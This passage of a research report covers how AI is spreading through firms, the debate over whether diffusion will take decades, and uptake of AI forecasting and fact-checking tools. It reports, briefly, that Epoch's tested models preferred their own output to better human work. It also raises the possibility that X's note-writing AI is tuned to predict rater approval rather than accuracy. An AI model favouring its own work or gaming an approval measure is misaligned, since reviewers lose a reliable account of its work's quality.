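All the startups took part in the same online accelerator program and had access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. The treated group attended workshops with case studies of companies that had reorganized production around AI, while the control group attended workshops on general entrepreneurship, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. Since both groups had the same tools and training, the experiment isolates the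 effect of knowing where to apply the tools.

Treated startups found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy, and completed 12% more tasks. They were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for outside investment was 39.5% lower, while their demand for labor didn't change. One startup in the program, which had no technical staff, built a chain of AI steps to classify work, check compliance and price bids. It went from no revenue to $40,000 in ten weeks.

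Those are large effects for a few workshops, and they came within weeks, but some need careful interpretation. The preregistered main outcomes in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025) are the number of AI uses, an index of progress and survival after six months, while revenue is a secondary outcome. The gains in revenue and investment were largest in the top tenth of firms, so the average is a poor guide to a typical startup. "Demand for investment" means how much founders expected to need. None of the registered outcomes directly measures the quality of the work, and the paper came out too soon to report six-month survival.

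The result still supports one part of David's account, since firms with the same technology did better when somebody showed them how others had reorganized around it. It doesn't show how hard it is to take apart an existing organization, because a startup has little to take apart. Kim and Koning (2026) found in *AI-Native Firms* that startups scale up knowledge work without large teams mainly by building AI into the product rather than just adding tools to existing workflows. Established organizations can rarely start by doing this.

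### How much carries over to public bodies?

None of this evidence comes from government, but in the respects that mattered most among manufacturers, a long-established agency looks more like an old plant than a startup. It has routines that work and staff who know them, and a new system can disrupt both. So it is reasonable to expect a temporary fall in performance, though agencies can't use figures from factories to predict how large it will be.

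In manufacturing, some of the reorganizing happened as new firms entered and competed with old ones. Many of North Carolina's cotton mills were new in the years that Damron studied, so their owners had no old shafts to remove. A government tax office seldom faces a new competitor. Uneven results are also harder for governments to accept than for investors. An investor in a hundred startups can do well if ten of them flourish, but a ministry with a hundred local offices has to answer for all of them.

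Gains would also be harder to see. Statisticians often value a public service at what it costs to provide, because nobody buys it at a market price. Suppose the firm in the earlier example were an agency with a constant budget of 100. Its measured output would be 100 before, during and after the redesign, so neither the dip nor the gain would appear. To detect them, the agency would have to measure something closer to its purpose, such as how accurate its assessments are or how long people wait for a decision.

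If officials added a forecasting tool's probabilities to the annex of a briefing but wrote the briefing as before, that would be the equivalent of the motor in the basement. The agency might get more from the tool by requiring a forecast while a decision is still open, assigning someone to ask the right questions, and keeping a record of how the forecasts turned out. Buying a better model won't bring about these changes in who does what and when.

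### Perhaps the technology is just not very useful

People can use the J-curve to explain away almost any disappointing result. If productivity falls, they can say organizations are investing, and if it stays flat, they can say the investment isn't finished. David's comparison has a similar weakness because he chose a technology already known to have succeeded. It leaves out technologies that disappointed for twenty years and never improved. When an AI tool shows small gains, the simplest explanation may be that it isn't much use for the job.

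The J-curve explains a delay in gains only if certain conditions hold, and others can check them. The organization must have made a hidden investment. In the worked example, staff spent time worth 5 on the redesign, which timesheets or interviews should reveal. An agency that only bought licenses has made no hidden investment that could produce gains later. The tool must also do its own narrow task well. If its forecasts are no more accurate than the staff's, and no cheaper or faster, a new procedure built around them is unlikely to help.

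Staff may have abandoned Sadun's AI sales assistant because it was poor, or because nobody gave them time to adapt it to their work. The fall in use alone doesn't show which, and Sadun thinks both played a part.

An experiment could separate the explanations by randomly assigning offices to get the tool, a redesign of their work, both or neither. Suppose that, compared with offices that got neither, performance rises by 1 point with the tool alone, 6 with the redesign alone and 15 with both. Then 8 of the 15 points come from combining the two, as the J-curve account would predict. If both together raised performance by only 7 points, 6 of them would come from the redesign, which the agency could have done without AI. The startup experiment can't separate the explanations because every firm in it had AI.

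The offices would also need time to get through the dip, so whoever runs the trial should decide beforehand how long to wait. Without a deadline, supporters of the tool can keep asking for more time.

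## How widely and deeply is AI used, and will it spread faster than earlier technologies?

By the autumn of 2026, estimates of the share of firms using AI ranged from a quarter to nearly nine in ten. They could all be right, because they define and count users differently. Only some include firms that use a chatbot just to draft emails, and some give a supermarket chain the same weight as a corner shop.

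### Counting firms, payments and workers

The US Census Bureau reports the lowest figure. Every two weeks it asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks, and some 20,000 reply. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's running record of the Census results, 24.6% said yes for 21 September to 4 October 2026. The figure was 17.3% in mid-November 2025.

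The Census Bureau has changed its question about AI use twice. It first asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services." *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of firms doing so rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%, so results from before and after that month aren't comparable. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that a presidential executive order led to the second change. Since 19 October 2026, the Bureau has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI," with a note that this used to be called AI. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

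Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bills for more than 85,000 American businesses, measures AI adoption from its customers' purchases rather than a survey. It counts a firm as an adopter in any month the firm pays for an AI product. This leaves out firms that use only free tools and includes firms whose staff never use the subscription. Ramp's customers may also be more willing than most firms to buy software, since they have all chosen an online spending platform.

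Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The consulting firm McKinsey put similar questions to 1,719 people in 97 countries. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that 36% of them work for organizations with revenue above $1 billion.

The Real-Time Population Survey asks American workers whether they use generative AI for their jobs. The share who do reached 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to 40.5% in the third. Brown (2026), in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*, could find no explanation for the drop, and one quarter is too short a period to establish a trend.

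| Source | Whose use | What counts as use | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, from Kent Applied | US businesses with employees | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 21 Sept.–4 Oct. 2026 | 24.6% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, from Brown | US workers | Generative AI for their job | July–Sept. 2026 | 40.5% |
| Ramp | Ramp's US customers | Any payment for an AI product | Sept. 2026 | 55.9% |
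| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | An executive reports that the firm uses AI | Nov. 2025–Jan. 2026 | 69% |
| McKinsey, from Benaich | Organizations in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

### Why the estimates differ

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three American surveys from the end of 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which runs the American part of the executive survey, found that 78% of the labor force worked at firms that used it.

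The Atlanta Fed weights each firm by its number of employees. This can greatly change the measured adoption rate, because firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers. If all of those firms used AI and no others did, adoption would be 0.9% by the Census Bureau's method and 56% by the Atlanta Fed's. Large firms do use AI more. In Willison's averages of the Census results to early October 2026, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with between 21% and 24% of those with fewer than 50.

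Allen thinks differences of this kind are probably the main reason for the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. This suggests that weighting accounts for only 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%, and that something else must account for the other 46.

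Allen offers several possible explanations for why executives report more AI use than the Census survey does. People who answer the Census survey may still think the question is about substantial use, and 10% or 11% of them don't know whether their firm uses AI. Executives may know more about their firms, but they may also overstate AI use because they feel they ought to be using it. None of the surveys can separate better knowledge from overstatement, so the executives' figures are best treated as an upper limit on how many people work somewhere that has AI. Allen treats them in roughly this way.

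### How fast is that?

The Census series is the best for measuring speed because its wording stayed the same from November 2025 to early October 2026. Over 46 weeks, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) rose from −1.56 to −1.12. If every firm will eventually adopt, the logistic curve gives a speed *b* of about 0.5 a year, and adoption takes about nine years to climb from 10% to 90% of its final level. If only half of firms will ever adopt, *b* is about 0.7 and the climb takes a little over six years. The old question gives a similar speed, with a *b* of 0.56, since by Allen's figures adoption rose from about 5.7% to 9.6% in the year to September 2025.

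Measured by the number of firms using it at all, AI seems to be spreading about as fast as a postwar household appliance. The appliances Van den Bulte studied had speeds of 0.32 in 1946 and 0.64 in 1980. The comparison is limited because it is between firms and households, and because less than a year of data can't settle where AI adoption will level off.

Individuals have moved faster. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) compared adoption starting from each technology's first mass-market product. They found that people took up generative AI at work as fast as they had taken up PCs, and that overall use grew faster than it had for PCs or the internet.

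Firms recently predicted their own adoption accurately. Around the start of 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 22% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. In July 2026, between 21% and 22% were using it.

### Widespread but shallow

Two-thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey use AI in a typical week, but they average only 1.5 hours, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Most of them are chief executives, chief financial officers and senior finance managers, so the survey doesn't measure how much their programmers use AI. Allen reports that 12% of American workers used generative AI every day in November 2025, compared with 41% who used it at all.

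In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers for their occupation, showed them its ten most important tasks from a government database, and asked which they did and which they used AI for. More than 20% of workers use AI in four out of five occupations, but only one occupation in six exceeds 70%, and no task does. The St. Louis Fed's summary of the study, published under the same title (2026), reports that fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who do them.

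People who do nearly identical work differ widely in whether they use AI. Part of the reason may be that getting started takes effort. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and that workers whose jobs include one task well suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. If learning the tool takes a one-time effort and people then find further uses, existing users should keep expanding their use for years, even without any new adopters. But learning won't remove every obstacle. Clerical workers use AI less than researchers had predicted from their tasks, and Bick and colleagues suspect that privacy and compliance rules are part of the reason. Use is higher than predicted where workers have a lot of autonomy.

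Firms' spending is even more uneven. Among Ramp's customers that pay for AI, the median firm spent $15.70 per employee in September 2026. The top 1% spent a median of $9,567.53 per employee, or about $115,000 a year. Spending is an imperfect measure of how deeply firms use AI because prices are falling. In the four weeks to 23 October, the firms whose AI bills Ramp tracks in detail spent 8.9% more on tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, but got 37.1% more of them.

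According to Census Bureau survey data reported by Tabarrok, 85% of firms using generative AI write or edit documents and emails with it, and 13% write computer code. Sixty-four percent of adopters had changed nothing about their business in order to use AI, 15% had built new workflows, and just over 1% had hired anyone with AI skills.

### Few effects so far

In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, 89% of executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. The 89% includes the 31% of firms that don't use AI. If all of those reported no effect on productivity, as one would expect, then so did 58 of the remaining 69 in every hundred, or about 84% of the firms that use AI. Many of these firms had probably been using it for much less than three years.

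Tabarrok finds the same in the Census answers. 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their employment in the previous six months, while 2.3% reported an increase because of AI and 2.0% a decrease.

The J-curve could explain why the 15% of adopters who built new workflows haven't seen gains yet, but it explains little about the 64% who changed nothing. A simpler explanation for that group is that better emails don't raise sales per employee enough for an executive to notice.

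The same executives expect larger effects over the next three years. On average they predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4%, and American executives predict 2.25%. Firms successfully forecast how many of them would adopt AI, but that isn't much reason to trust their productivity predictions, since a firm can't simply decide to become more productive the way it can decide to adopt AI.

### What happened when Epoch AI tried to automate itself

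Firms may use AI lightly because the models can't yet do the work. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index described earlier, tested this by giving models tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant context and use the necessary tools themselves, and the staff graded them by the standard they expect of a colleague.

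In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 such tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November 2026, Hong's article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* added results for their successors. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, but no model met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

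An 82% score can still leave an employer with most of the supervision, because someone has to find the missing 18%, and a model that can't distinguish its own work from better work won't flag it. On the other hand, if Epoch graded both rounds the same way, the best score rose 17 points in a month, which is faster than any change in the history of factory motors. Epoch's tasks are few and come from one unusual employer, and many organizations would accept work that Epoch would send back.

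The two November models score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index, but their scores on Epoch's real work differ by 17 points. A firm would have learned very little from the index about which model to choose.

### The case for decades

The best-known argument that AI will transform the economy over decades, however fast the models improve, is a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A central claim of theirs is that benchmarks measure the wrong thing. For example, GPT-4 reportedly outscored about 90% of test takers on the bar exam, but the exam rewards memorized law, and lawyers spend their days on work that has no single correct answer.

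Narayanan and Kapoor begin with tasks where mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier research, they compiled about 50 cases of using statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of abuse. Most relied on decades-old methods, usually regression with a few hand-picked variables. Hardly any used more complex machine learning, and none used the kind of model behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because nobody can anticipate everything a complicated model will do once it is in use, and regulators often require evidence of an attempt to do so.

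Their main example is a tool from Epic, which makes software for hospital records. It was supposed to warn doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave physicians many false alarms. One of the model's variables was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. That variable is an excellent sign of sepsis in old records, but it's useless as a warning on a ward because a doctor who prescribes the antibiotics already suspects the condition.

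The Epic example is stronger evidence that hospitals should be cautious about AI than that they already are, because hospitals did adopt the tool and its problems emerged there. A similar problem can arise when testing an AI forecaster on past events, since the model may seem to have predicted an outcome that was described in its training data.

Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a "capability-reliability gap" between what a model can do and what it does consistently. Suppose a job has 100 steps and an AI agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the agent finishes the job correctly 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Improving from 99% to 99.9% can take years when each failure has serious consequences. Self-driving cars and game-playing programs both improved through repeated practice and correction,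 but the cars took over two decades because developers had to avoid crashes while the cars learned.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that unwritten, or tacit, knowledge keeps organizations from learning to use AI all at once. Privacy rules can prevent them from pooling what they learn. Finding missing knowledge about people or the economy may take experiments that society won't allow anyone to run quickly.

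### What has changed since 2025

Some of the essay's numbers are now out of date, though the pattern of many users and light use has held up better. To show how shallow adoption was, Narayanan and Kapoor cited an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. At that time 33% of workers used it for their jobs, and by May 2026 45% did.

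Narayanan and Kapoor also judged AI's effect on real software engineering to be modest, and gave booking travel as an example of a task agents couldn't do reliably. OpenAI now says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, and install and test software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it succeeds 72.6% of the time and takes roughly 40 minutes per task, whereas an earlier OpenAI model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Agents can do much more than they could in early 2025, but Astra still fails more than one in four tasks on this test, and few businesses would accept that failure rate from a clerk updating customer records.

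Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that simple errors and hallucinations are no longer AI's main problem, and that the remaining gaps are harder to describe. This could slow adoption in one respect, because it is harder for a manager to write a rule for catching a dull choice of research question than one for catching invented citations.

Narayanan and Kapoor haven't changed their main conclusion. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework remains correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. Even then, he argued, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organization based on the premise that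 human and organizational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI capabilities will. They also call advanced AI transformative and want serious institutional reform, so describing AI as "normal" technology doesn't mean they expect its effects to be minor.

The exception for a discontinuity is reasonable, but it makes the thesis harder to test. If AI spreads much faster than expected after 2027, supporters can say a discontinuity has occurred. It would help if they specified in advance what would count as one.

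### The case for faster diffusion

Most of the delay with electricity came from things AI doesn't need, such as new power lines and rebuilt factories. An office that wants to use a language model already has computers and an internet connection, so it can start the same day. Staff give the model instructions in ordinary English, so they don't need to learn a programming language. The provider can also improve an online service without the office replacing any machines.

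AI may also spread faster than earlier technologies because it can help with the complementary investment it requires. Factories needed builders and engineers to make use of electric motors, but much of the investment for AI is office work, such as connecting databases, documenting how a process runs, writing training material and testing the result. AI agents increasingly do these tasks, whereas no earlier technology could help install itself. If agents get good at this work, the slow stage of adoption will shorten as models improve, and the history of motors and mainframes will be a poor guide to how fast AI spreads.

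Organizations that can't adapt may also lose out to new ones that have no old practices to change. Kim and Koning's startups built AI into the product from the beginning. Allen cites research that found AI-related business formation jumped in 2023, after ChatGPT launched, and younger firms are more active users. There is a small sign of this in the Census figures too, where firms with one to four employees use AI slightly more (23.3%) than those with five to nine (21.1%), although larger firms normally lead.

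*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that they chose the wrong comparison because AI resembles social media, search engines and smartphones, which spread within years, more than it resembles the PC. It adds that surveys of adults leave out companies' automated use of models and probably miss the heaviest users. This objection is strong, because a program can send a model a million requests overnight without appearing in a survey of adults, and Ramp's top 1% would hardly affect a survey that counts firms. But the reply concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably "closer to right than wrong" on whether the labor market will be unrecognizable by 2035.

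*AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will be able to do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. Developers can pay people to record themselves doing any task and then train AI on the recordings. Anyone who expects this to work should also expect the obstacles, including tacit knowledge, to disappear one by one.

The main weakness in this argument is that AI agents still need permission. An agent can write the program that connects a forecasting tool to a hospital's records, but a person has to authorize it to read them and take the blame if a patient dies. Cheap tools also don't ensure that people know where to apply them, as Kim and colleagues' experiment with startups showed. So the case that AI will spread quickly is strong for work that an organization can hand over without asking anyone, but much weaker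 where a regulator, a court or an opposing party has to agree.

### Software development as a test

Programmers adopted AI quickly. Okta, which sells login software to businesses and can see which applications their staff use, dates generative AI's first mainstream success in companies to June 2022, when GitHub released Copilot, a tool that completes lines of code. Within four years, the tools went from finishing lines to doing whole jobs. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 90% of its own code, and that some companies now write very little by hand. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, tested GPT-6 Astra on practical tasks before its release and placed it in a new class of models that are fully capable engineers.

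This is evidence against the essay's 2025 account of software, which held that AI's effect was modest and that coding benchmarks exaggerated it. It is also evidence against any general rule that deep use must take decades, because software firms have old habits, customers and unwritten knowledge, as other firms do.

Yet programming lacks most of the obstacles on Narayanan and Kapoor's list, and AI may have spread quickly there because its work is easy to check. A programmer can run the code, see within minutes whether it passes its tests, and undo a bad change before any customer sees it. Much of the information a model needs is in files it can read. Programmers often choose their own tools, and the people building the models are also programmers, so they notice what is missing.

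The result is consistent with both views, so it is a weaker test than it first appears, but it does narrow the disagreement. Those who expect fast diffusion need to show that other work will become as easy to check as code, or that organizations will stop insisting on checking. If diffusion is instead to take decades, the obstacles outside coding must be more than bad software that could be fixed in a few years. Coding is also a small part of the economy. If 13% of firms that use generative AI use it for code, that is only about 2% of all firms.

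Some safety-relevant tools produce results that are easy to check, and others don't. Engineers can check a program that looks for security flaws much as they check ordinary code, by running the attack it finds and seeing whether it works. A forecast that gives a 70% chance of war next year will take a year to check, and even then one outcome is weak evidence of whether 70% was the right probability. Negotiators may never find out whether another settlement would have been better.

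### What data would decide between them?

More surveys of whether firms use AI will add little. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reports that the share of businesses using AI is on course to reach nearly 100%, and Ramp's researchers now measure spending per employee instead.

The Census Bureau could learn more by tracking the 64% of adopters that changed nothing. If their output per worker starts rising faster than that of similar firms without AI, then people can benefit from AI without the long reorganization that electricity required, and the history in the previous sections is less relevant. If only firms that built new workflows see gains, the evidence will favor Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But well-run firms may be more likely to build new workflows, so an experiment that helped randomly chosen firms build them would be more convincing than a survey.

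Another useful measure is how much work organizations let AI agents finish alone. Brown cites a 2026 survey by the Wharton School in which two-thirds of departments used AI agents but only 17% let an agent complete a task without a person approving each step. If that share rose quickly in hospitals and banks as well as in software teams, it would be good evidence that unreliable models had been the obstacle and that better ones had removed it. If models kept improving but the share did not change, the obstacle would more likely be liability or habit.

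Evidence on whether better models bring in new users is mixed. In November 2025, adoption among Ramp's customers was flat at 45%. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* attributed the previous surge to a leap in model capabilities whose effect had faded, and named further technical progress as one thing that could restart growth. Much better models then arrived, and the share of firms paying for AI rose to 55.9% by September 2026. But in the third quarter of 2026, when models were stronger than ever, the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs fell.

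Repeating the same detailed questions would help to sort this out. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from the British government's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, is the second wave of a survey begun in early 2025. Interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026 and asked what share of staff used AI, how often, what the firm spent on it and what hindered its use, then interviewed 50 of them at length. One aim is to find out whether firms have overcome earlier barriers or met new ones. If firms that once named a lack of skills now name legal responsibility, then training has fixed the skills problem and more of it won't speed up adoption. If every barrier fell at once but use stayed light, that would suggest that the firms had found little worth doing with AI.

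## How far have AI tools for forecasting, fact-checking and decisions been adopted, and what holds them back?

Individuals already use AI on a large scale to find things out and decide what to do. On the social network X, people reply to doubtful posts with "@grok is this true?" and Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, answers. X treats such questions as a sign that a post may need a corrective note. According to Miller and colleagues, about 24,000 posts a day drew at least one such question in June 2026. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) use AI every day.

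Use by institutions is much harder to measure. The surveys in the previous section count firms and workers that use AI, so a company whose staff ask a chatbot about a supplier counts the same as one whose board won't approve an investment without an AI forecast. None of them counts decisions made with AI. The closest count comes from a US intelligence project that predates chatbots. Analysts cited its forecasts in about two finished reports a year.

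Forethought's design sketches describe 13 epistemic tools that institutions and individuals might one day use. The tools for public debate include software that flags persuasive but misleading sentences, and "reliability tracking," which would attach a warning to people whose past statements turned out badly. Those for personal decisions include automated briefings and a "guardian angel" that warns users who are about to do something they might regret. Those for strategic awareness include forecasts on demand, scenario planning and automated analysis of public sources. Most of the evidence concerns forecasts on demand and AI-written corrections, because these already exist in some form.

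### Prediction markets inside companies

Organizations had access to good forecasts before language models could make them. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract trades at 60 cents, the traders collectively give the event about a 60% chance.

*Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021), a report for a lending company considering a prediction market, lists more than two dozen well-known organizations that had tried one. Some corporate markets have forecast well. At Siemens, traders correctly expected a software project to miss its deadline when the usual planning tools suggested it could be met. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous company, and found that their forecasts had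 a mean squared error (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) up to 25% lower than that of experts' forecasts.

Most companies that tried internal prediction markets stopped after a trial. Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended when the company stopped collaborating with academics at Caltech. Google's first market, Prophit, wound down because its founders left and nobody knew what to do with it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Google employees started another in 2020, so the idea can return, but it has depended on a few enthusiasts. Yagudin and colleagues advised their client against an internal market, with some exceptions. They were much more confident that these markets fail to catch on than they were about the reasons.

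### The US intelligence community's market

The best-documented failure is the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which opened on a classified network in 2010 and traded in points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made roughly 190,000 forecasts on it. One official estimated that analysts cited the results in 10 to 20 finished reports over the market's lifetime.

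No agency wanted to run the intelligence community's prediction market permanently. The National Intelligence Council took it over from IARPA, the community's research agency, and then handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that operating a mature system was outside their mandate, and its funding ran out in 2020. IARPA had also sponsored a forecasting competition from 2010 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project won by training its forecasters, grouping them into teams and giving the best of them more weight, and its forecasts were more accurate than the market's. None of the officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include such forecasts in a finished report.

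It is less certain that the market beat ordinary analysis. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, asked experienced analysts to translate the wording of 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports into probabilities, and concluded that the market was more accurate. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputed this because the analysts had stated their own forecasts before translating the reports, so their opinions may have influenced the probabilities they assigned.

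Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals and sorted their explanations for the failure. Fifteen pointed to bureaucratic politics, 14 to decision-makers' lack of interest and 12 to a lack of awareness that the forecasts were accurate. Only two mentioned difficulty of use, and only two said the method was opaque. These counts are rough, because the question was about how to get future forecasting projects past the research stage, and an answer counted toward a category if any of the three researchers thought it fit. Still, the gap between 12 and 2 is large enough to suggest that an easier interface would not have kept the market running.

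Most of those who mentioned policymakers' lack of interest thought it would be enough for one sufficiently senior official to ask to see the forecasts.

### How good are AI forecasters, and who acts on them?

An AI forecaster is usually a leading language model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked FutureSearch's forecaster whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human "superforecaster," someone with an exceptional forecasting record, gave 5% to 10%. Three similar answers might all be wrong, so contests with many questions provide better evidence.

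Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of the ten best AI programs with a team of ten professional forecasters. A score of zero would mean a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far:

| Season | AI team's score against professionals | Were the professionals significantly better? |
|---|---|---|
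| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The best AI forecasters are now roughly level with professionals. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion on its own benchmark in July. A year earlier de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people, though he now works with an AI forecasting company. In Wilson's results, however, four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI program, and a team of all 274 programs scored −12.08. An organization that picked a program at random would probably get much worse forecasts than the best programs produce.

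Traders are the clearest example of people using AI forecasts. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet real money. A trader can act on a forecast without anyone's approval, keeps the profit, and soon learns whether the forecast was right.

Institutions that make policy have few of these advantages. Dan Schwarz, who created Google's current internal market, was later chief technology officer of Metaculus and now runs FutureSearch, reviews the record in Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026). He finds real demand for markets that track risks. During the 2026 war with Iran, for example, energy traders and shipping companies could use the odds, which reached many professionals through the news. But he also writes that Metaculus has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts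 over ten years with minimal effect on institutions. (A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.)

De Neufville thinks part of the problem is that a probability alone isn't much help. A minister who hears that a ceasefire has a 30% chance of collapsing also needs to know why, and what would change the figure. Human forecasters were usually too slow and expensive to explore all the alternatives, but an AI forecaster can answer follow-up questions. That is a plausible reason to expect AI forecasters to be used more than prediction markets were. One risk is that people will prefer a chatbot's account to a market price even when the chatbot is less accurate, as Schwarz bets they will.

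### AI fact-checking at scale

Of these three uses, fact-checking is the one where a large organization routinely uses AI. On X's Community Notes, the number of notes reaching the public each day rose by 86% between the start of September 2025, just before the first AI writer arrived, and September 2026. Miller and colleagues, who work on the program, found that X's own AI writer makes better use of volunteer raters' time than human writers do. Of the ratings on its notes, 29% went to notes that reached the public, compared with 17% for the top human writers.

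They consider the AI notes an addition to human work because 42% of posts with a public note had notes only from AI. That figure may overstate the addition, since some volunteers may have skipped a post because it already had a decent note. When X's AI writer and someone else both proposed a note on the same post, X's AI writer was first 60% of the time.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran a separate test with their own AI writer on the platform, although both have also published with X's team. Raters found 13.1% of the AI writer's notes helpful enough to publish. On this measure, it did better than 84.7% of all human writers and 78.4% of those who had written at least 30 notes. Raters rejected about 1.1% of its notes as unhelpful, compared with 4.1% of human notes.

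All of these measure what raters found helpful. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but it appeared in 2024, before AI wrote any. A similar study of AI-written notes would be useful because X trained its writer on what raters had liked before, and the writer's filters discard drafts that raters would probably dislike. A high rate of helpful notes could therefore reflect skill at predicting raters as well as skill at finding out what is true. Since February 2026, volunteers have also been able to shape AI drafts directly through ratings and suggestions, which Grok uses to revise its first version, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes.

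There is less evidence about AI tools for professional fact-checkers. DiResta's program, described earlier, runs on the live platform, but Miller and colleagues point out that researchers have tested other AI fact-checking systems mostly by comparing them with existing fact-checks or by recruiting people to judge them. Neither method shows whether a newsroom would keep using the tool. Professionals still matter to the automated notes, because crowd-written notes on common falsehoods tend to build on professional fact-checks, according to research cited by Miller and colleagues. Meta has ended its professional fact-checking program in the United States, so AI notes could become more common while some of the fact-checks that support them disappear.

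### Research

Scientists have taken up AI quickly. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) cites a worldwide survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier. Codreanu and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions, surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of that time into more research. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that frequent AI users may be overrepresented because the scientists came from online panels.

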